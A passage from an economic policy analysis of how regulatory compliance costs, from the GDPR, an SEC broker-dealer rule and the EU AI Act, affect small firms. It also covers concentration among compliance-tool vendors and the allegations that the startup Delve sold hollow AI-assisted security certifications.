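The websites seem to have made these choices themselves. Few vendors left the European market, and the largest that did had served only 101 of the sites. Visitors' consent choices don't explain the change either, since concentration rose by about 17% both on sites with a known consent tool and on sites without one. The law's focus on personal data does seem to matter, since concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably handled such data and by 5.6% among the rest.

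It is harder to say why websites preferred the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues observed the websites' choices but not their reasons. They mention that websites may have thought the large vendors legally safer, or may have liked their products better. Saving paperwork is an unlikely motive. Websites kept Google and Facebook even though neither had joined the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent, which meant a website had to send each of them a separate signal.

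By the end of 2018, the average site had slightly more vendors than before the GDPR, and overall concentration was back to its old level. In the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson and colleagues report that the effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators had scrutinised most. Their model offers one explanation for the rebound. A website's expected profit is:

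expected profit = (1 − φ − 0.04α)R − payments to vendors

When a website thinks a fine is more likely, the extra revenue a vendor brings is worth less to it, so it buys less from vendors, and the vendors with the highest costs are the first to lose all their business. When the site thinks a fine is less likely, the process reverses. Regulators did not fine any website over its vendors in 2018, and sites may have stopped worrying about fines.

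Differences between countries support this. Sites whose visitors came mostly from countries with lax regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July, while sites in the strictest countries took until the end of the year. But the industry was also growing, and the study has no control group, so the figures for late 2018 are less reliable than those for the first week. The rebound therefore doesn't show that a strictly enforced law would be harmless to small vendors. Only a third of the broken links between sites and vendors had reconnected by December, so the dropped vendors had not regained most of their lost customers.

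The way fines are calculated also affected websites' choices. The GDPR sets them as a share of worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks a large fine for little gain if it breaks the law. Three months after the deadline, sites where Europeans made up less than a tenth of the audience used about six fewer vendors for a European visitor than for an American one.

### Lost data and lost products

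The best-known figure on lost products comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps. New apps also arrived at about half the previous rate. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted.

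The estimate of how many apps left is probably too high. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford point out in a 2022 reply that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time, on a scale it never had before. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the quarters after the GDPR took effect, and had lost 8% beforehand. The fall in new apps is better supported, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry halved in Apple's store too. Google's removals can't explain that, though something else that affected both stores could.

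Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Asked what was difficult about the GDPR, 85% named administrative burdens, the most common complaint. Of the developers who earned money from adverts, 38% reported lower revenue. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey doesn't show whether paperwork or lost revenue caused the withdrawals. One developer had removed several small apps to reduce legal risk because the law was unclear. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage.

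*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond websites and apps. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms operating only within the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than they would have if their usage had changed in line with the American firms'.

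Demirer and colleagues estimated that the cost of data would have had to rise by 22% on average to cause that change. The figure was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. Total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Firms spend more than three times as much on computing as on data, and the two together are a small part of most firms' costs.

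AI could do some of the work behind that 22%, which includes record-keeping and security as well as the risk of penalties. The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as the first legal review, so these percentages probably understate a small firm's total burden.

Small firms may also find it harder to get consent. The law professor John Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, describes a study in which recorded revenue fell by 16.7% at small online shops and 7.9% at larger ones. The study attributes the difference to consent rates. Actual revenue may have fallen less in both groups, because a site can't record the purchases of people who refuse tracking. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also found small websites vulnerable, though the harm did not shrink steadily as sites got bigger.

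### Paperwork and profits

Demirer and colleagues cite surveys in which GDPR compliance cost small and medium-sized businesses $1.7 million and large ones $70 million. Large firms paid about 41 times as much, so much of the cost grew with firm size.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They compared firms whose industries sold a lot to European consumers with firms whose industries sold little, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Profits at the exposed technology firms fell by 2.1% while sales did not change, which points to higher costs rather than lost demand. The effect tapered off after a year, as expected if firms were paying to set up new systems.

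Frey and Presidente conclude that smaller companies carried most of the GDPR's burden, but their evidence on firm size is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Their data over-represent large, old and productive firms. They leave out EU firms, to avoid confusing the GDPR's effects with those of other events in the European economy, and they don't claim to have proved cause and effect. The figures by firm size in circulation come from a 2022 draft, which put the fall in profits at 8.5% for small firms and 7.9% for large ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law. Among IT firms the gap was much wider, 12.5% against 4.6%. The draft's average fall of 8% came from a different sample, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Frey told Tech Monitor that the law had benefited bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones, but in the draft large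 IT firms also lost profits, though less than small ones.

Unchanged average sales are consistent with the evidence on lost customers. If a website drops a small vendor and gives the work to a large one, the average stays the same.

### Privacy gains, and firms that adapted

Yun reviewed 31 studies of the GDPR and calls the law a cautionary tale. He concludes that it brought some privacy gains at a substantial cost, which fell disproportionately on small firms, and that it discouraged start-ups and competition. One of the studies found that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. But several of the studies were unpublished, and the review includes the 8% profit figure from Frey and Presidente's draft. The effects also varied less neatly with size than Yun's summary suggests, since one study of web traffic found that small and large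 sites lost visitors while medium-sized ones held steady or grew.

The GDPR brought modest privacy gains. On European news sites, cookies from outside companies fell by 22% within about two months. Another study in Yun's review found that the average number of trackers per site rose from about 12 to 19 on websites subject to the GDPR, and from about 12 to 21 in a control group. Some compliance was superficial, since only 4% of 2,000 popular websites offered a clear way to opt out in their cookie notice. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, though partly because an earlier trend continued. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in the spread of trackers across apps in Google's British store.

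Some firms adapted well. Yun describes a study by Lefrere and colleagues in which EU news and media sites produced as much content as American ones and drew as many visitors. But some of them may have done so by claiming a "legitimate interest" in the data instead of asking for consent, which protects the business more than the reader. Technology firms also patented new ways to comply, including a "Data Consent Manager" mentioned in VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*. New sellers of consent software soon weakened the early leader's position, according to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024). *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) also reports that small firms lost ground, but suggests that closer scrutiny of them could encourage better privacy technology, though there is little evidence of this so far.

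### Telling the effects apart in an AI rule

Janßen and colleagues' model of app developers can help to separate paperwork from lost revenue. A developer keeps an existing app if:

ρ − Δ > ΔC

Here ρ is what the app would earn without the rule, Δ is the revenue the rule takes away, and ΔC is the cost of bringing the app into compliance. Suppose an app would earn $20,000, the rule takes away $8,000 of that, and compliance costs $15,000. The developer would be spending $15,000 to earn $12,000, so the app goes. If AI cuts the cost of compliance to $5,000, the app survives and makes $7,000. But if the rule takes away $16,000 of revenue, only $4,000 is left, and the app goes even at the lower cost. (All the figures in this example and the next are invented.)

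Whether a small firm loses customers also depends on the buyer's costs. Suppose the small firm from the earlier worked example, with revenue of $5 million, sells hiring software to 50 employers at $100,000 each. The cheap compliance tool saves it $280,000 a year, so it could cut its price by $5,600 per employer. Now suppose one employer has worldwide revenue of $500 million and risks a fine of 4% of that, or $20 million, if the software breaks the law. If that employer believes that using a small supplier raises the chance of a fine by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost is $20,000, more than three times the price cut, so it has reason to switch to a large supplier.

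AI could help small firms more by lowering the employer's estimate of the risk than by lowering the price. To lower that estimate, it would have to produce evidence of compliance that the employer trusts and the regulator accepts.

The table lists what to look for in a proposed rule. The signs of lost customers are partly inferences from the GDPR, since nobody has tested them on an AI rule.

| Effect on small firms | Signs in the rule | What to ask firms | How much automation helps |
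|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Duties that end in records, notices or reports | How many hours and how much in fees would these take? | A lot |
| Lost data or products | Limits on data, features or uses, or consent that people can refuse | How much revenue depends on them? | Little, except where a product is close to breaking even |
| Lost customers | Liability for businesses that buy the product, fines based on their worldwide revenue, or vague standards | Are buyers asking for guarantees or cutting their list of suppliers? | Some, if it lowers prices or makes a small supplier's compliance easier to prove |

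A city ban on facial recognition hurts firms almost entirely by taking products off the market, so cheaper compliance would barely change the case against it. The burden of California's SB 53 is closer to paperwork. The EU's AI Act could affect the ten-person hiring firm in all three ways. The firm has to produce a technical file, gaps in its data could keep its product off the market, and its customers have legal duties of their own, which could push them toward larger vendors.

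Once a rule is in force, accounts and sales records can help show which effect is strongest. If small firms' profits fall while their sales hold up, paperwork is the likely cause. If sales fall because firms have withdrawn products or can no longer use data, cheaper paperwork will bring back only the products that were close to breaking even. If small firms' sales fall while large competitors gain share, the next step is to ask customers why they switched, because they may have wanted a better product rather than a safer supplier. Comparing the regulated part of the market with the rest also helps, as Johnson and colleagues did with vendors that handle personal data.

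This check requires good records from before the rule takes effect. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the GDPR, and most of the change came within days of the deadline. The AI Act's rules for hiring software start in December 2027, so researchers still have about a year to make more than one record of which companies sell this software to European employers.

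## Find out who owns the compliance tools and what they charge

A small supplier that has to prove its compliance to nervous customers will often rent a tool to do it. The price of that tool, p, was an input to the burden formula, but it depends on who owns the tool and how easily the supplier can stop using it.

A tool that automates a share a of the fixed compliance cost F saves a firm aF a year. The firm and the vendor divide that saving between them:

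firm's share = aF − p

vendor's share = p − c

Here c is the vendor's yearly cost of serving the firm. In the worked example, the tool saves the small firm $300,000. The firm keeps $280,000 of that if the vendor charges $20,000, and $20,000 if the vendor charges $280,000.

A firm choosing its first tool won't pay more than its cheapest alternative, which may be another vendor or its own staff. A firm that already has a tool is in a weaker position, because leaving costs money too. Its vendor can charge up to:

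highest price = rival's price + S/T

S is the cost of switching, such as moving records, retraining staff and paying an exit fee, and T is the number of years the firm expects to use the new tool. Suppose a rival charges $20,000 a year, switching costs $150,000, and the firm would keep the new tool for five years. The current vendor can then charge up to $50,000 before leaving pays. (These figures are invented.)

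### Four kinds of ownership

| Who owns the tools | What a small firm pays | Likely effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms build their own | The cost of doing the work by hand, or whatever a larger competitor charges for its tool | Their costs hardly change while large firms' costs fall |
| A few vendors sell to everyone | A price that can approach the cost of doing the work without the tool | They save little, and large customers can bargain for discounts |
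| Many vendors compete | A price close to the vendor's own cost | They save a lot, though a flat price is still a larger share of a small firm's revenue |
| The tools are free or public | Set-up, computing and staff time | They save the most, if they employ somebody who can run the tool |

If the ten-person firm rented a larger rival's tool to write its technical file, it would have to show that rival how its hiring software works. The rival would also have little reason to keep the tool cheap.

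When only a few vendors sell compliance tools, a large firm can get a lower price by threatening to build its own, which a small firm can't do. Free tools avoid this problem, but someone still has to pay to update them whenever the law changes.

### What a 2014 rule did to broker-dealers

The best evidence on compliance technology and firm size comes from American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues (2024) studied a rule change that applied only to "carrying" firms, the roughly 5% of broker-dealers that hold their customers' money and securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended its Rule 17a-5 after several large Ponzi schemes and the collapse of the broker MF Global. For financial years ending on or after 1 June 2014, managers of carrying firms had to state that their controls would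 prevent or promptly detect violations of certain rules. The firms had to be able to show, moment by moment, that they had enough capital and kept customers' assets apart from their own.

The other broker-dealers pass their customers' assets to a carrying firm and share their fees with it, so they did not have to make the new statement and served as the comparison group. Both kinds of firm charge customers similar fees, and firms hardly ever switch from one kind to the other. The study compares them from 2010 to 2017. Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, a summary from Kowaleski's university, gives the sample as 3,317 broker-dealers, though the number varies by test with the data available.

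Before the change, many carrying firms ran systems they had built years earlier and struggled to explain to auditors how their reports worked. Afterwards they bought new technology. Among firms without enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins a company's accounts, reporting and operations in one system, the chance of installing it rose by 16 percentage points more at carrying firms than at the others. Carrying firms also added 19% more servers. They hired more people with technical skills for compliance work, but the increase in traditional compliance jobs was not statistically significant.

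The table shows the effect on budgets and profits. The "largest" firms are the top tenth by number of employees, and the "smaller" firms are the rest.

| Change at carrying firms relative to others | All firms | Largest firms | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology budget | +24% | +4% (not significant) | +29% |
| Yearly profit, in percentage points of the firm's capital before the rule | −13.7 | +0.2 (not significant) | −20.8 |

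Texas McCombs reports that smaller firms' budgets rose 30% and their profits fell 24%. The published paper puts the budget increase at 29% and the fall in annual profits at 20.8% of a firm's capital before the rule, not of its profits. A smaller firm with $1 million of capital would have earned about $208,000 a year less than it otherwise would.

The profit result is less reliable than the budget result. Only about 3% of the smaller firms compared were carrying firms, so the profit estimate is based on few cases, and it is significant only at the 10% level. Still, other measures of profit and other definitions of "small" gave a similar pattern. Firms with weak technology before the rule also lost about twice as much as firms with good technology.

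The spending had some side benefits. The chance that a carrying firm received a customer complaint in a given year fell by 4.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 13% across all firms in the sample. The complaints mostly concerned bad advice or unauthorized trades, which the amendment did not cover. Charoenwong and colleagues trace the fall to software for tracking customers and monitoring staff, which carrying firms added after improving their records. In their tests, they found little sign that closer attention from regulators or auditors explained the fall, though they can't rule it out.

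A numerical example of their reasoning shows why a rule can lead a firm to buy software that the rule doesn't require. Suppose ERP costs $500,000, customer-tracking software that needs ERP costs another $100,000, and the tracking software brings in $300,000. No firm would spend $600,000 to gain $300,000. But once a rule forces the firm to buy ERP, the tracking software costs only $100,000 more, so it is worth buying. It reduces the firm's loss from $500,000 to $300,000.

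In practice the savings were much smaller than that. Smaller firms' technology budgets rose by more than ten times what they saved in damages from avoided complaints. Large firms also have more customers, and so more data for training such software.

The market then became more concentrated. In 2014, the yearly chance of making an acquisition doubled among larger carrying firms that already had good technology, but did not rise among small firms or large firms with poor technology. Advisers also became more likely to leave non-carrying firms for carrying ones. In counties where carrying firms employed an above-average share of brokerage staff, the number of carrying firms fell by about 7% and their Herfindahl–Hirschman index rose by about 290 points, compared with an average of about 3,470 across all counties. The index for other broker-dealers barely changed. The index uses each firm's share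 of local employees, so it shows only indirectly which firms won customers.

The study measures technology that firms bought because of a rule, not a fall in the price of compliance. The SEC raised F, and ERP was an expensive way to comply. McKinsey estimates that three quarters of ERP projects run late or over budget. The study also has no comparison group that met the rule by hand, so it can't show whether small firms would have done better without the software. It supports the narrower conclusion that when a rule in effect requires a large investment in technology, small firms pay for it out of profit and well-equipped large firms buy up competitors.

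The comparison group is the roughly 95% of broker-dealers that avoid the strictest requirements by sending their customers' assets to another firm, usually a larger one, and giving up part of their fees. This is an example of small firms renting compliance from bigger competitors. They stay in business, but on terms that depend on those competitors.

### Three companies run most banks' systems

American banks show what can happen when a few vendors sell to almost everyone. A bank's core system is the software that keeps its accounts, processes deposits and loans, and produces financial records. Any tool that checks a bank's compliance is likely to need data from this system. The Kansas City Fed compiled the market shares of the three largest core providers in a 2024 briefing, using surveys of banks and credit unions, which are member-owned lenders.

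| Provider | Share of banks, 2022 | Share of credit unions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiserv | 42% | 31% |
| Jack Henry | 21% | 12% |
| FIS | 9% | 3% |
| All three | 72% | 46% |

The bank shares, including those of three smaller vendors in the briefing, give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of at least 2,350. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The shares are based on the number of banks using each vendor rather than on sales, and FIS is more prominent among large banks than its 9% share suggests.

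Bankers complain most about fees. In a 2020 survey by the American Bankers Association (ABA), more than half named the charges for connecting another company's product and for upgrades as the worst terms in their contracts. Fewer did so in 2022, but both charges stayed among the top three complaints. Some contracts make the provider the sole owner of any modification to the system, even one made for a particular bank. Contracts can run to hundreds of pages, and the cost of leaving early may be hard to find. In interviews, a few community banks told Kansas City Fed researchers that a small bank may pay as much as a large one to add a new service. Such a charge is another fixed cost, set by the vendor.

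In the 2022 survey, 46% of banks using one of the three big providers were dissatisfied, compared with 27% of banks using a smaller one. Yet 61% of banks had been with their provider for more than ten years, and most expected to renew. High switching costs would explain why unhappy customers stay. Small banks were more satisfied than large ones. About 40% of banks with less than $500 million in assets were dissatisfied or neutral, compared with nearly 80% of those with more than $5 billion. The Kansas City Fed says it is hard to tell whether the providers use their market power.

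New competitors have not changed the market much. Finxact, one of the most prominent newcomers, sold itself to Fiserv in 2022. The large providers have made some concessions. In 2020 FIS began offering some small banks a flat monthly subscription with no minimum term and clearly stated exit fees. Jack Henry has opened its systems to more than 200 outside vendors.

Regulators have taken up the complaints since late 2025:

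- In November 2025 the OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2025) asked how problems with these vendors affected small banks' ability to compete. According to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025), the questions covered billing errors, the difficulty of moving data, and whether vendors had caused banks to break the law.
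- In January 2026 the community banks' trade group, ICBA (2026), asked for less duplicated supervision, better information about vendors, and systems that work together more easily.
- In August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was in early talks with trade groups about a body that would certify technology vendors, as reported by Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*. Vendors would volunteer for the checks.
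- On 11 September the OCC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on the risks of using outside vendors and issued a statement on supervising core providers. The regulators said that providers sometimes give banks little transparency, according to Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*.
- On 13 November the OCC extended the time for comments on the guidance, as the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) record.

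Certification could save small banks a lot of repeated work. If, hypothetically, 1,000 banks each spent 40 hours examining the same vendor, they would spend 40,000 hours on work that one careful examination could do for all of them. But certification alone doesn't lower the price or make it easier to leave a vendor. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities. A small bank would still carry the legal risk of a tool it did not build and may not be able to inspect. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes this as a dependency risk that arises when a bank lacks the power to negotiate.

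Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, hopes AI will help small banks catch up. American Banker's *OCC's Gould fleshes out goals for core provider review* quotes him as wanting to keep AI from becoming "the exclusive purview of just the largest banks". He said at the time that the agency was still gathering facts.

### Mergers among vendors, and a market that stayed open

Companies that make compliance software attract buyers because demand for it is growing. Juniper Research, which Texas McCombs cites, expects businesses to spend $208 billion on RegTech in 2028, up from $30 billion in 2020.

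Several makers of software for banks' regulatory reports have been sold. In 2023 the stock exchange operator Nasdaq agreed to buy Adenza for $10.5 billion. Adenza was formed in a merger that included AxiomSL, a leading maker of reporting software. In 2025 the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer agreed to sell its finance, risk and regulatory reporting unit for about €450 million to Regnology, a German company that sells the same kind of software.

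A merger like Regnology's can reduce costs, because reporting rules differ by country and change often, and a larger vendor can spread the work of keeping up with them over more customers. But it also leaves one fewer bidder when a bank's contract comes up for renewal. A regulator could learn which effect is larger by comparing what small banks pay at their first renewal after the merger with what they paid before. A large international bank is less vulnerable to price increases because it can afford to maintain some reporting software of its own.

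Consent-management software puts up a website's cookie notice, records each visitor's choice and passes it on to advertisers. The GDPR created most of the demand for these tools, but the early leader lost market share for a while, probably because customers could switch so easily. A website can replace one tool with another by changing a few lines of code, and the advertising industry has a standard format for the signal the tools send. A bank that changes its core system, by contrast, has to move every customer's account.

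The market has since become less open. Two of the larger European sellers, Usercentrics and the maker of Cookiebot, merged in 2021. Since January 2024, Google has required websites that use its advertising products to collect European visitors' consent through a tool it has certified. Google has certified many tools and offers a free one itself. A small website therefore pays little or nothing for this part of its compliance, but Google, the largest company in online advertising, decides which tools are acceptable.

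For an AI rule, it may help to look at how a compliance tool stores and sends its records. If the records use a common format, a customer can take them to another vendor, which keeps the price near the vendor's cost. If only the vendor's software can read them, the cost of switching rises every year the customer stays, and the vendor can charge more.

### Who sells AI compliance and testing tools

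The market for tools that help firms comply with AI rules is young, but it already includes specialist vendors, large software companies, AI developers and governments.

Credo AI and Holistic AI specialize in AI-governance software, which typically keeps a register of the AI systems a company uses, matches each system with the laws that apply to it, and collects the documents that show compliance. IBM sells a competing product, and so does OneTrust, which started in privacy software. Vanta and Drata, whose software gathers evidence for security certificates, also help companies prepare for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That is a fair number of competitors for a new market, but many sellers of business software give prices only on request, so a ten-person firm may need several sales calls to find out the price.

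Makers of testing tools have been bought faster. These tools attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to make a chatbot reveal private data. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All three buyers are large security companies, which can sell the tests as part of a bigger package. That suits large customers that already buy the package, but small ones may want only the tests.

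Frontier developers have also been buying toolmakers or hiring their staff. In August 2025 Anthropic hired most of the team behind Humanloop, a start-up that sold software for evaluating AI applications. Humanloop closed its service the next month, and its customers had to bear the cost of switching. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests AI applications for security flaws.

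Promptfoo's open-source licence gives its users some protection, because anyone may copy the released version and keep developing it. OpenAI, the new owner, can still assign its best engineers to a paid product and let the free one fall behind. Companies that compete with OpenAI may also hesitate to use a paid service that would let OpenAI see where their systems are weak.

The developers also sell their own compliance features. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced ways for customers on their enterprise plans to export records of how employees use their chatbots, so that compliance software can check the records. A ten-person firm would normally buy a cheaper plan than these.

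Governments supply some of the free tools. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks and grades the results. It works with models from many developers, and outside contributors have added ready-made tests. Anthropic built Petri, a free tool for auditing models' behaviour, on top of Inspect.

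Inspect is free to download, but the user needs a programmer and has to pay for the computing. The ten-person firm could use it to check whether its software ranks older applicants lower, if the firm wrote the test and found suitable data. Inspect would not write the firm's technical file or risk-management plan.

Singapore's AI Verify comes closer to what such a firm needs. It combines technical tests with a checklist of the company's own procedures and produces a report, and its code has been open source since 2023. But the report follows Singapore's framework, so a European firm would have to work out which parts of the AI Act it covers.

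### New vendors or new gatekeepers

General-purpose AI models should make it easier to start selling compliance tools. Vendors once had to turn each law into software by hand, write templates and update both whenever the law changed. A language model can do much of that work, so a few people can now build a tool that used to take a large team. With more sellers, prices should fall towards vendors' own costs.

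Customers can also use the models instead of buying a specialist tool. Revell (2026), in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*, argues that business licences for general AI services offer small banks a way past the limits that a handful of core vendors impose. If the ten-person firm could do the work with a $5,000 licence and $35,000 of staff time, even the only specialist in the market could not charge it much more than $40,000. The firm benefits from this limit even if it never uses the general model for compliance.

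That works only if the AI can access the firm's records. A bank's records are in its core system, whose owner may charge for connecting an outside product, and bankers have named that charge as one of the worst terms in their contracts. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community banks are relying on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk. So the company that holds a small bank's data, rather than the company that makes the AI, probably controls whether the bank can use these tools. The ten-person software firm is better placed because it usually controls its own code, logs and test results.

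AI developers could become gatekeepers because some compliance vendors depend on their models. A start-up that builds its compliance tool on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model buys its main input from a company that could launch the same product. The developer could charge more for the model, or include a similar tool in its own subscription. The conflict is sharper when the rule regulates AI developers themselves, because a large developer could then be selling its smaller competitors the tool they need to comply. It might also lobby to keep the rule as it is.

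A higher price for the model would probably do little damage by itself. If a compliance tool costs $20,000 a year and $5,000 of that goes to the AI developer, doubling the developer's price would add $5,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $5 million. Bundling is a bigger threat to the independent vendors, since few customers will pay $20,000 for something that comes with a subscription they already have. Small firms would welcome bundling at first, but they would be worse off later if the independent vendors closed and the price of the subscription rose.

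Competition among the developers limits this danger. Several companies sell models that can draft a technical file, and others release models that anyone can download and run. A vendor can usually switch models for far less than a bank spends to change its core system. For ordinary paperwork, AI tools therefore look more like consent software than core banking software, and low prices seem more likely.

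Outside testers can do only limited testing of the most advanced models without the developer's cooperation, because the deepest tests need access to the inside of the model or to unreleased versions. The tests can also use a lot of computing. The developer has both, along with the staff who know the model best. Free software such as Inspect makes tests cheaper to run but can't give anyone access. A small developer can test its own model with this software, but may lack both the computing and the staff to run as many tests as a large one. This is the part of the market where a few large companies are most likely to own the important tools, and a safety rule for frontier models would depend heavily on it.

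Someone judging a proposed rule can check much of this by asking at least three vendors what they would charge a firm with ten employees and a firm with a thousand. They can also ask what it would cost to leave after three years, and whether the customer could take its records along in a format that another tool can read. They can then look up who owns each vendor. If the only sellers compete with the small firms the rule covers, the estimate should set both a and p to zero for the small firms, which assumes they do the work by hand, and apply the savings from automation only to the large ones.

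## Test whether cheap compliance is real

A cheap compliance tool helps a small firm only if buyers and regulators accept what it produces. They can't inspect every product, so they treat a technical file or certificate as a sign that the firm did the compliance work. AI makes these documents much cheaper to produce, whether or not the firm did that work.

### Evidence of compliance and compliance itself

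For the ten-person firm, complying may mean rebuilding its hiring software. Producing the evidence means writing a report on the software's tests, which a language model can do in minutes, and a false report is no harder to write than a true one. When people wrote these reports by hand, buyers had a little protection, because describing a bias test convincingly required knowing how to run one.

Some evidence is both cheap to collect and hard to fake. If software reads the encryption setting on every laptop each night and stores the result, the record comes directly from the laptops. A written policy that all laptops are encrypted shows only that somebody approved the wording. A useful test of a compliance tool is how much of its evidence comes directly from the firm's systems.

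Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Suppose a regulator wants staff to recognise biased results and measures this by the share who finish a training course. Firms will shorten the course until everybody finishes it, and the figure will reach 100% without anyone learning much. A real case is pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher.

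Cheap paperwork can make a document less informative even if no firm behaves worse. In an invented example, 70 of 100 firms comply with a rule and 30 do not.

| | Paperwork by hand | Paperwork by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant firms with a good file | 63 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Non-compliant firms with a good file | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Chance that a firm with a good file complies | 91% | 72% |

A buyer who knew nothing about a firm would put the chance that it complies at 70%, so the AI-written file adds almost no information. Some firms may then notice that a good file is enough and stop doing the compliance work.

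### The allegations against Delve

Delve sold fast, AI-assisted certification to start-ups. Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded it in 2023. The investment firm Insight Partners led a $32 million funding round in July 2025, and its *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* reported more than 500 customers. By spring 2026, Delve claimed more than 1,700.

Much of its business was SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion, based on evidence, on whether a company's security controls are sound. The reports are voluntary, but large customers often require one before they buy software. The "Type II" version covers how well the controls worked over a set period.

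In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, described a sales call in which the company promised compliance for ten hours of work. The price started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The $6,000 also covered certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the testing alone would have cost $29,600.

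By this account, Delve gave the customer a public web page listing its security measures before any work had been done. The page later listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that never took place. The customer also adopted ready-made policies that it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. If this is accurate, the customer too was aiming for the certificate rather than security, as Goodhart's law predicts.

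The more serious allegations against Delve rest on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of customers' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes the allegations, and Delve denies them in its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| What the accusers allege | What Delve answers |
|---|---|
| 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports share nearly identical text, including grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports give the auditor's conclusion in the same words, with the same word missing. | Overlap is normal, because customers adopt a standard set of controls and the auditors supply the templates. |
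| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the audits. | Delve provides a draft. Licensed auditors then run their own tests and issue the final report. |
| Delve supplied minutes of board meetings and records of tests that never happened. | These were templates for customers to edit. |
| Nearly all customers went to two audit firms that approved whatever they received. | Customers can choose any auditor, and other compliance platforms use the same firms. |

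In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik described the leaked file as the company's audit-tracking spreadsheet, so the file was genuine. Delve also says that a draft report comes before the auditors' independent tests. It is still disputed whether the drafts already contained the conclusions and whether the auditors tested anything.

The matching text is weaker evidence than it looks, since a shared template would produce it even if every audit was honest. DeepDelver also recalls Delve's staff saying that no customer had ever failed an audit and that the auditors had never flagged a problem. If they did say that, it is a worse sign, because careful auditors who examine hundreds of young companies should find problems at a few. The best check on the audits would be the auditors' working papers, with the date of each test.

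Kaushik blames a cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied its internal data. That may be true, but it has more to do with how the accuser got the documents than with whether the audits were real.

### What investors, auditors and courts did

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kocalar called this "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, but Captain Compliance promotes one of Delve's rivals. It also reports that Insight Partners took down an article explaining its investment. The firm seems to have restored it later.

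In early April, Kaushik apologised and wrote that Delve had grown too quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve dropped some audit firms from its network without naming them and offered every active customer a free second audit. It also halted all automation that touched the audits, which removed some of the speed it had been selling.

ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) describes five lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. Mercor confirmed the breach (Nolan, 2026). Hackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used. One of the suits, in federal court in Texas, also names Delve. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates through Delve.

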